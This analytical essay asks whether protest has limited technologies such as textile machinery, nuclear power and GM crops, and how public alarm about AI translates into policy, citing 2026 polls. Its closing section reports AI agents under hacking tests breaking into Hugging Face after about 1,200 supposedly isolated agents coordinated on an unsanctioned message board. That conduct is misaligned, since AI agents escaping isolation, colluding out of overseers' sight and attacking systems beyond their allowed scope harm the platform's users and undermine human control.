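The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and northern England who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, usually at night. Knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed the knitting frames of employers who cut pay or sold shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a time, but employers kept using the machines.

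The Swing riots of 1830 may have achieved more. Farm labourers attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks and had taken away much of their winter work. They attacked 514 of the machines in the second half of 1830, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with threshing machines and 13.6% in parishes without them.

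Parishes with more threshing machines might have had more riots for some other reason, so Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more prone to unrest in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, but it doesn't show whether the riots then limited the machines' use.

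A 2017 working paper version, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. This result is best treated as unconfirmed because the 2020 article does not include it. In 1969, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé had also concluded that threshing machines did not return on the same scale. But farmers had reasons besides fear of another attack to do without the machines, since labour was cheap in the riot counties and the early machines were expensive and unreliable.

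The rioters came closest to winning an official limit when some local magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, but the national government rebuked those magistrates. The army ended the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. By the 1850s, steam-powered threshing was common.

### The occupation at Wyhl

On 18 February 1975, about 300 local people stopped construction of a nuclear power station in Wyhl, then a village of about 3,000 people on the Rhine in south-west Germany. They walked onto the site just after work began. Environment & Society Portal's *Anti-nuclear protest, Wyhl, Germany, 1975* describes most of them as middle-aged farmers and vintners. The station would have been the largest in the world, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant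 in Wyhl (1975)*. Police cleared the site within days, but thousands of people came back and retook it.

The occupiers had years of practice. People along the Upper Rhine had been protesting against reactors since 1971, according to the Environment & Society Portal. In December 1973 activists held a week-long "trial-squat" at a proposed reactor site in Switzerland, and in September 1974 they occupied the site of a lead-processing plant in French Alsace.

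The second occupation at Wyhl lasted for most of the year. *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb's comparison of antinuclear movements in 18 countries, reports that it ended when the state government, the building contractor and the protesters informally agreed to a moratorium. Opponents had also sued, and in March 1975 a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had allowed construction to continue during their lawsuit, because it was not convinced that a pause would cause an electricity shortage.

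Higher courts eventually ruled in favour of the plant, but the company never built it. By 1983 the state's premier, Lothar Späth, was saying that the region did not need the electricity yet. The original plans had assumed that demand would grow by 7% a year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. At that rate, demand would have doubled about every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis.

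Slower demand is therefore a serious rival explanation, but it does not make the protest irrelevant. The occupation and the lawsuits delayed construction long enough for the forecasts to change. Without that delay, the company would probably have spent so much on the plant by the early 1980s that finishing it made sense. It also helped that many protesters were conservative voters in a conservative state, so the government could not easily dismiss them as outside agitators.

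### Mass arrests at Seabrook

Wyhl inspired American activists to try something similar at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where a utility was building two reactors. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 members and supporters of the Clamshell Alliance, a group committed to nonviolence, marched onto the site. Police arrested 1,414 people the next day. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The story made national news and encouraged people elsewhere to form similar groups.

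The utility cancelled the second reactor in 1984 and went bankrupt in 1988. The first reactor began commercial operation in 1990, more than a decade late, and still produces electricity.

It is hard to say how much of that delay the arrests caused, because the plant also faced other obstacles. Regulators stopped work for a time in a dispute over the cooling system's effect on marine life. In 1979 New Hampshire barred the utility from charging customers for the plant before it was running, which made construction harder to finance. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation of the area. The occupation lasted about a day and, unlike the one at Wyhl, did not physically hold up construction. It did make the plant a national controversy, which may have encouraged politicians and lawyers to keep fighting it.

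### Do institutions decide what protest can win?

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He argued that a country's institutions largely determine what such a movement can achieve, and his study became the standard account.

According to Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997), Kitschelt classified countries by how open their political systems were and how strong their states were. A political system is open if outsiders can easily get their demands heard, for instance because it has many parties and a legislature independent of the government. A state is strong if it can carry out its decisions, which is easier with a centralised administration, control over the economy and courts that rarely interfere. Kitschelt expected movements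 to work through open systems and confront closed ones.

| | Open to new demands | Closed to new demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong at carrying out policy** | Sweden: protesters work within the system and win both access and policy changes | France: protesters confront the state and win little |
| **Weak at carrying out policy** | United States: protesters work within the system and win access but few policy changes | West Germany: protesters confront the state and win little access and few policy changes |

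In a weak state, where the government has to deal with independent courts and regional authorities, a movement that cannot change policy may still obstruct it. The government may remain committed to nuclear power but struggle to get reactors built. This helps explain why the plant at Wyhl was never built even though West Germany officially continued its nuclear programme.

Kitschelt had only one country for each combination, so any other difference between France and Sweden could explain their results equally well. Honda also reports the criticism that institutions change slowly, so they cannot explain why a movement grows, fades or switches tactics within a few years. The scheme doesn't fit Seabrook well, since protesters there confronted the state in a country where Kitschelt expected them to work through the state's institutions.

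France and West Germany are a closer test of disruption because both had large and sometimes violent protests. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Creys-Malville in south-eastern France. Protesters fought with police, and one protester died. Kolb writes that the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered, and that the government did not change its nuclear policy at all.

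In late 1976 thousands of people fought police at Brokdorf in northern Germany, where a company had moved equipment onto a reactor site overnight. The clashes put nuclear power at the top of the national news and political agenda. Regional branches of both governing parties began to oppose it. The national government moved from wanting as much nuclear power as possible to wanting only as much as necessary, and the authorities required a workable plan for radioactive waste before granting new licences. They issued no construction licences for nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982.

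Kolb thinks disruption worked in West Germany because politicians were divided and feared losing votes to the new Green Party. In France, the Socialists could agree only to criticise the nuclear industry's profits, not the technology. French opponents also had little chance in court, because France had no atomic energy law and they could challenge only the licensing procedure. German law required every precaution that science and technology allowed, which gave judges much more to examine.

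Kolb's account of West Germany is plausible but slightly overstates the effect of disruption. Kolb counts the stricter safety law of August 1976 among the effects of the protests, but the law passed before the violence at Brokdorf, so only Wyhl and earlier protests could have influenced it. The Brokdorf reactor still opened in 1986 and ran until 2021.

### Countries that hardly needed disruption

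Kolb argues that earlier researchers drew the wrong lessons because they kept studying the same few countries, usually ones with large movements. He measures the share of a country's planned reactors that never went into service or closed because of opposition. A country that planned 20 reactors and completed 12 would score 40%. This is better than comparing how much nuclear power countries use. Nuclear plants supplied 37% of Switzerland's electricity and 12% of Canada's, but Kolb considers the Swiss movement far more successful because Switzerland had planned to build much more.

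Across the 18 countries, stronger movements did not prevent a significantly larger share of reactors. Movements did better where politicians disagreed about nuclear power, where the public opposed it and where no reactor yet existed. Governments that have already spent heavily on a technology have more to lose by abandoning it. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway gave up their plans before building anything.

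The campaigns in Denmark, Ireland and Austria were mostly peaceful. Denmark's prime minister stopped the nuclear part of the country's energy plan in 1976 after polls showed strong opposition. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended an antinuclear festival near a proposed plant site in 1978. Two years later the main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power, and the government postponed the plant and never revived it. Austria had already finished a plant at Zwentendorf when voters rejected it in 1978 by 50.47% to 49.53%, and the country has never used nuclear power.

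Kolb suggests that leaders in these countries were already listening, so activists did not turn to disruption. Because campaigners tend to escalate when a government refuses to change course, disruptive campaigns face harder cases on average. A simple comparison of success rates would therefore make disruption look less effective than it is, and would not show that peaceful tactics work better.

Kolb's measure includes planned reactors that companies dropped because they were too expensive, which exaggerates the effect of protest. With only 18 countries, it is also hard to separate causes that occur together. For example, the countries without reactors were small, had divided politicians and had publics that disliked nuclear power.

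### Costs and accidents

Many economists would say that nuclear power stalled because it became too expensive. Protest may have added to the expense, because each year in court adds interest before the plant earns anything. A hypothetical company that borrows $1 billion at 10% interest when construction starts owes about $1.6 billion after five years and $2.6 billion after ten. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that nuclear electricity in Germany would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without court delays and changes in safety requirements. The difference includes the cost of safety measures that engineers might have wanted anyway.

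*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) offers further evidence from the United States, where nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. Expensive labour or land probably does not explain the difference, since it would have raised the cost of both. Opposition could explain it, because it focused on nuclear power at the time, and some leading environmentalists even preferred coal. This evidence is only suggestive, since those states could have differed in other ways that affected only nuclear plants.

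Protest cannot explain the whole decline in reactor orders. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, two years before the arrests at Seabrook. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive.

A country's other sources of energy may also matter. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* observes that countries with their own gas or oil planned small nuclear programmes and were more open to public concerns. But Kolb found no meaningful link between dependence on imported energy and the share of planned reactors that a country abandoned. Both could be right, because having gas or oil may lead a government to plan fewer reactors without making it more likely to abandon them.

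Accidents are the other main rival explanation. In Spain, the Socialist Party adopted a firm antinuclear position only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and it halted five unfinished reactors after winning the 1982 election. Two were at Lemóniz in the Basque Country, where the separatist group ETA had bombed the site and had already stopped work by murdering engineers. But the other three were elsewhere, so ETA's violence does not explain the national policy.

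Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the Chernobyl accident slowed the worldwide growth in the number of nuclear plants, mainly by lengthening construction delays in democracies. As a result, countries kept older and less safe plants running for longer, which antinuclear campaigners did not want. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, and Qian believes that energy companies' political influence was an important cause. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) calls the accident just one factor in the industry's troubles.

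Kolb left out the period after Chernobyl to separate the accident's effects from those of protest. This makes the early limits easier to interpret, but accidents and protest also had combined effects. West Germany's antinuclear movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out of nuclear power. In 2010, a later government extended the plants' operating lives. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, huge crowds protested, and the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, the state that had once tried to build a nuclear plant at Wyhl. Chancellor Angela Merkel returned to a phase-out, and the last German plants closed in April 2023.

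The French campaign against Creys-Malville did not stop the reactor from opening in 1986, but a government that included the Greens decided in 1997 to close it. By then the reactor had a long record of technical trouble, so the closure was not a clear victory for the protesters of 20 years earlier. Other limits have been less durable, such as Belgium's 2003 law to phase out nuclear power, which was repealed in 2025.

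### The campaign against GM crops

Nuclear power had caused serious accidents, but Europe restricted genetically modified (GM) crops without any comparable disaster. Scientists alter these crops' genes, for instance so that the plants survive weedkiller. Most scientific reviews have found approved GM foods as safe to eat as conventional ones. The case is therefore evidence of how campaigners can win a limit, whether or not the limit is wise.

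In the early 1990s few Europeans paid attention to GM technology. That changed after March 1996, when the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef infected with mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. Shipments of American GM soya began to arrive later that year, and officials again told the public that the food was safe. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, added to the unease.

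Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Mad cow disease cannot be the only cause, because Greece had almost no cases but had the largest increase of the three. News coverage of GM food also became more frequent and more hostile in these years, and environmental groups expanded their campaigns.

Those groups petitioned, lobbied and held small theatrical protests, but they also blocked ships and destroyed crops. O'Brien (2021) found that 33 of 50 direct actions against British field trials were covert. Activists who pull up plants at night and leave no message are trying to make research more expensive, not to persuade anyone. The number of GM field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The attacks probably contributed to that drop, but companies also had less reason to test crops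 they did not expect to be able to sell.

### Lyng and the jury

Greenpeace destroyed crops openly. Early on 26 July 1999, 28 activists led by its UK director, Peter Melchett, began to cut down a trial plot of GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk. The farmers confronted them with tractors, and police arrested the activists.

The activists admitted in court what they had done, but argued that they had a lawful excuse because pollen from the maize could have contaminated neighbouring crops. The first jury cleared them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of that charge in September 2000.

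The acquittal was remarkable because the defendants had openly destroyed someone else's crop, and it probably made similar actions seem less risky. It is weak evidence of public opinion, since English juries do not give reasons and twelve people are too small a sample.

Lyng, the best-known attack on GM crops, also came too late to have caused the most important limits. Several European governments had announced in June 1999 that they would block new GM approvals, and Britain's main supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products before that. Earlier attacks on crops might have influenced those decisions.

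### Why supermarkets gave in

From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and they sold well until the controversy over GM food grew. In March 1998 Iceland, a frozen food chain, became the first big British retailer to promise that its own-brand products would contain no GM ingredients. The other major chains followed by the spring of 1999, under pressure from groups such as Friends of the Earth.

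The retailers had little to lose by conceding, as the cost theory discussed earlier would predict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chain has annual sales of £10 billion and earns 10 pence of profit on each pound of sales it might lose. Losing 1% of its sales would cost it £10 million a year in profit. If avoiding GM ingredients costs the same amount, a manager who feared losing more than 1% of sales would drop them, even with no evidence that customers had started to leave. Once one chain had done so, its rivals also had to fear losing worried shoppers to it.

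This fear may have mattered more than crop destruction because supermarkets controlled the market. Activists could destroy individual fields of maize, while a supermarket could tell all its suppliers to stop using GM ingredients, including imported ones grown beyond the reach of British activists. Farmers had little reason to plant crops that food companies wouldn't buy. In the United States, activists also destroyed GM crops, and at the end of 1999 a radical environmental group set fire to a university office connected with GM research. But most American retailers kept selling GM food, and farmers planted more GM crops every year.

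The American comparison is not conclusive, because Europe and America also differed in regulation and in how much people trusted food regulators. Crop destruction may have helped to frighten retailers by keeping the subject in the news. Supermarkets did not start the political change, since Austria and Luxembourg banned an EU-approved GM maize in 1997, a year before the supermarket chain Iceland acted.

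### The European moratorium

National governments had a say in whether the EU approved a GM crop, so campaigners did not need to win over every country. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Public opposition in these countries was already strong before the late 1990s. Green parties were in several European governments at the time, including France's and Germany's.

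The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004, a de facto moratorium that governments applied without passing a law. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, but by then the EU had replaced it with stricter permanent rules.

Europe's limit on growing GM crops has lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. But Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock, and in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many plants made with newer gene-editing methods from most of the GM rules.

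In a later French case, it is hard to credit the outcome to one tactic. In January 2008 the farmer and activist José Bové went on hunger strike to demand a ban on GM crops. Within about ten days the government moved to suspend the only GM crop that French farmers were growing. But it had promised to do so the previous autumn, and an official committee had just raised doubts about the crop. The hunger strike did not create the policy, though it may have made it harder for ministers to delay it.

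### The wheat at Rothamsted

In 2012 a group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would destroy a trial of GM wheat at Rothamsted Research, a publicly supported institute north of London. Scientists had altered the wheat to give off a scent that aphids release when they are in danger, in the hope that farmers could use less insecticide.

Before the protest, the scientists replied with a video and an open letter in which they explained the experiment, asked the activists not to destroy years of work and offered to debate them. More than 6,000 people signed a petition in support of the research. One intruder caused minor damage a week before the protest. On the day itself, police kept a crowd of a few hundred away from the field.

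News coverage was much more favorable to the scientists than it had been to biotechnology companies in 1999. The activists could not easily present the dispute as a fight against a big corporation, because the work was publicly funded and the institute had promised not to patent the results. Supporters of animal research had rallied similarly in Oxford in 2006. Still, a petition is evidence only that the scientists had committed supporters. No one seems to have tested by survey whether the threat changed the wider public's view of GM crops.

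Security against the threat still cost about £2.2 million, roughly three times as much as the research. The scientists finished the trial and found that the wheat did not keep aphids away. Public sympathy for the researchers helped to save this one experiment, but it did not remove the wider limit on GM crops, which British farmers still do not grow commercially.

### What Harrison takes from these cases

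In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, uses these histories to ask whether protesters could slow the development of AI. Harrison is responding to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argues that powerful general-purpose technologies almost always spread. Harrison thinks AI is better compared with technologies that had similar commercial or strategic backing and raised similar fears. These include nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, ozone-depleting chemicals and experiments in cooling the planet, as well as nuclear power and GM crops.

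Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's moratorium on GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 points. The estimates for all the cases are personal judgements, most of them based on only a few hours of reading, though Harrison studied GM crops in more depth.

Harrison corrected the original definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, found that it treated a limit as certain once people had protested. If a moratorium had a 40% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it, protest added 30 percentage points, but the original method would have given 60 because it subtracted 40 from 100. The estimates still show which cases Harrison finds most convincing, but they are not a sound basis for calculating the chances of an AI campaign.

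Some of the lessons probably transfer. The GM campaign suggests that small groups can help restrict a profitable technology even if there hasn't been a disaster, as long as the public is uneasy and some institution can act on that unease. The GM and nuclear cases both suggest that allies in government matter a great deal. The Danish and Irish cases also suggest that a limit is easier to win before anyone has invested heavily.

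These earlier technologies differ greatly from AI, however. Shoppers gave up almost nothing by avoiding GM food, while hundreds of millions of people were already using AI when Harrison wrote. A nuclear plant needs a particular site for decades, which gives its opponents many chances to stop it. Opponents can also block a data centre, but the company can often build it elsewhere and can copy a finished AI model in moments.

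Another reader, Mikhail Samin, objected that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying than earlier industries had, and that governments see AI as uniquely important for competing with other countries. Harrison replied that nuclear power and fossil fuels had also involved huge sums, and that Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme although some politicians thought the country's security depended on it. That is a fair answer to the claim that strategic technologies can never be limited. But Sweden also doubted that a few bombs would protect it and wanted the money for other things, so protest did not have to overcome the strategic argument alone. Harrison's comparison of company resources is also out of date, because it uses valuations of about $30 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Anthropic, a tiny fraction of what they are worth now.

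Waiting for an accident to change people's minds could also be more dangerous with AI. A third reader, Michael Dello, pointed out that people used nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and GM crops before restricting them. If a future AI system caused irreversible harm, limiting it afterwards would be too late.

### The problem with studying successes

Harrison looked for cases in which protest "might have been influential" in restraining a technology. This is a reasonable way to answer Suleyman, because a few good examples are enough to show that limits are possible, but cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often protest succeeds.

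Suppose governments limit 8 of 40 technologies that face disruptive protest, and 8 of another 40 that face only lawful protest. The success rate is 20% in both groups, so disruption makes no difference. But a researcher who studies only the 8 limits that followed disruption, and not the 32 cases where disruption failed, may conclude that disruption works.

Kolb's findings depended on which countries were included. Among the 14 that had gone ahead with nuclear construction, open political institutions were linked to greater success for the movement, consistent with Kitschelt's theory. When Kolb added the four countries that had never started construction, the link was no longer statistically significant.

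Selection bias can also hide successes. One of Harrison's readers suggested that people forget technologies that protesters stopped early, because those technologies seem doomed in hindsight. Harrison agreed that hindsight could distort the record this way. Short, successful campaigns also leave fewer traces than long, unsuccessful ones.

Redden and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, including software for detecting fraud and recognising faces. These systems may be closer to AI than reactors or maize are, but Harrison mentions them only in a footnote. Harrison left them out because governments had adopted them mainly to work more efficiently, not to make a profit or compete with rivals, but says that protest was key to many of the cancellations. A fairer test would compare these systems with similar ones that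 survived, and record which faced protest, which tactics the protesters used and whether an agency later brought a cancelled system back.

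## Does public alarm about a technology become support for limits?

People who fear a technology usually support restricting it, but few care enough to make a government act. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, yet in a July survey by the news outlet Puck (2026), only 4% of voters ranked AI first or second among the country's most important issues. Cultural alarm is widespread fear of a technology that comes from books, films, public warnings and news of accidents. It seems to change policy mainly when a real event confirms the warning and officials already have the power to respond.

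### Fear, salience and support for a rule

Fear of a technology doesn't always lead people to think about it often or to favour a particular rule. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may still vote on the price of food, and someone who worries about AI every day may oppose a moratorium because they expect Chinese companies to carry on regardless. Views of current policy matter too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German survey from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate.

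Fear of a technology and support for limiting it tend to go together. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On average, respondents in every country agreed that "AI requires regulation", and those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals. Proposals that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than those that put innovation first, and the preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI risky. But the researchers could not assign people to be afraid, so the survey doesn't show that frightening someone would change their preferences. People who already like regulation may be quicker to call AI risky.

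Even sincere support may not affect how people vote. A hypothetical legislator has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 favour a limit and 20,000 oppose it, perhaps because they work in the industry. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would vote on this issue alone, backing the limit wins 1,600 votes and loses 2,000. The legislator therefore does better to oppose the limit, although four in five voters favour it. If alarm raised the share of supporters who vote on this issue alone to 4%, backing the limit would win 3,200 votes and still lose 2,000, even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

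### Frightening messages need a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that warns people of a danger to get them to act against it, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would work (0.43, against 0.21 for messages that didn't). Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting a vaccination.

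*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises one explanation, a widely used theory called the extended parallel process model. According to the theory, people frightened by a message either try to control the danger, by doing what the message recommends, or try to control their fear, for instance by rejecting the message. The theory predicts that they will choose the first if they believe the recommended action is within their power and will work.

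Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals succeed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think these appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Researchers also have less evidence about what people do than about what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study in the review that measured behaviour found that a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

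Most of this research concerns personal health, so its findings may not apply to politics. A patient can get vaccinated in minutes, while someone who wants a limit on AI needs thousands of other people to act, and then a legislature. *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, from the University of Georgia, reports that 67% of Americans in a February 2026 Pew survey had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. If the health findings do apply, a campaign that describes the danger vividly without addressing that doubt will lose much of its effect.

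### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. ABC had publicised the date, so researchers could interview people before and after the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed national samples this way and found hardly any change in opinions on nuclear policy. Some smaller studies found that viewers thought more about nuclear war and considered themselves less likely to survive it.

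The Day After, ABC's 1983 film about nuclear war, had little room to change minds. Large majorities already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, and weeks of publicity may have affected people before researchers first interviewed them. The film also contained no specific policy recommendation. Its closing text expressed the hope that nations would find a way to prevent nuclear war, and immediately afterwards ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who defended the government's policy. Viewers who wanted to act on their fear could conclude that the country needed either fewer missiles or more.

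President Reagan reacted in much the same way. He watched the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but he also took it as a reason to maintain a strong deterrent. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate that class of missile. Admirers of the film give it some of the credit, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted a deal.

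### An alarm that came true

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear power station, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979. The federal regulator then issued no new operating licences for about a year.

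Nobody can separate the film's effect from the accident's, because the two came so close together and the polls were nearly two years apart. The accident probably mattered far more, since approval fell to 34% after Chernobyl in 1986, when no such film had just come out. *The China Syndrome* may still have helped people make sense of confusing news, and it gave them a reason to distrust the company's reassurances.

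Unlike *The Day After*, the accident also required officials to make a decision. A regulator already decided whether each plant could operate, and it could withhold a licence without a new law. An existing antinuclear movement was ready to organise newly worried people.

### Warnings about AI

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime researchers of AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods, and they call for an international treaty to stop its development. The book became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released a statement calling for a ban on such "superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed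 it. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about hopes and fears for AI, came out in January 2026.

There seems to be no before-and-after study of any of these, so their effect on public opinion is unknown. Sales and signatures are poor evidence of that effect, since people who buy such a book or sign such a statement are often already worried.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more throughout. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It is little evidence that alarm becomes support for limits, because people can be concerned about a technology without supporting limits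 on it, and the researchers measured reactions to a few headlines.

### What Americans want done about AI

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when asked to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A rule against one danger might do little about the other. For instance, checks on who can use a model would not prevent a company from losing control of it.

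Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls on the pace of AI.

| Poll (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, adults | What should AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
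| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| *The Economist*/YouGov, 2–5 October, registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

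In polls taken about a week apart, CBS found that 55% of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop development, while Quinnipiac found 77%. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for stopping and made the stop sound temporary, while CBS's gave no reason. Support for an unconditional ban would likely be closer to the 12% who told CBS that development should stop.

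Milder limits are more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Democratic and Republican voters also agree more on rules than their leaders do. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in the summer of 2026.

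### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

Polls of AI's salience, including Puck's, produce very different figures because they measure it differently. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in closely fought districts about priorities for Congress. A later AP-NORC poll, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), let people name many issues.

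| Poll (2026) | What people chose | AI | Leading comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | The one issue Congress should make a top priority | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Puck, July | The first or second most important issue facing the country | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | All the issues that were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

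The 1% and 35% in the second-to-last column come from different kinds of question, so the difference between them should not be read as a surge. People who can name only one issue will rarely name AI, but they may include it in a long list. In all the polls, AI ranked well below the cost of living. Officials seem to have noticed. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

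Data centres, which house AI computers, may be an exception in some places. According to EconoTimes, 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they would oppose one in their community, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. Local opponents can also ask their council to refuse permission to build, which it can often do. But many object to noise or electricity bills rather than to AI, so they may be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else.

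### Which harms move people to act?

Social Change Lab, which surveyed the public about Just Stop Oil, has considered why AI had produced no mass movement by 2025. Its article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. The group argues that grievances about AI were scattered and often abstract, and that many people enjoyed using chatbots more than they feared them.

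The article's examples of resistance involve harm to particular people or objections to a particular use. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios replacing them, and Google employees opposed the company's work on military drones. Activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Social Change Lab says that arrest forced San Francisco to ban the technology, but the city passed the ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

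These cases suggest that people act more readily over a job or an arrest than over human extinction, though there are too few to establish this. The workers' employers could also resolve their complaints by signing a contract or dropping a project.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A trigger event is a disaster or injustice that makes a danger concrete. Social Change Lab argues that such events mostly amplify existing movements. This makes sense because public attention fades quickly, as Gethin and Pons found for American protests. If a campaign has to found an organisation and draft a proposal after the event, most people may have stopped paying attention by the time it is ready.

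In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The damage was limited. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable. The attack resembled what the books and open letters had warned about, but it left no injured victims for the public to sympathise with.

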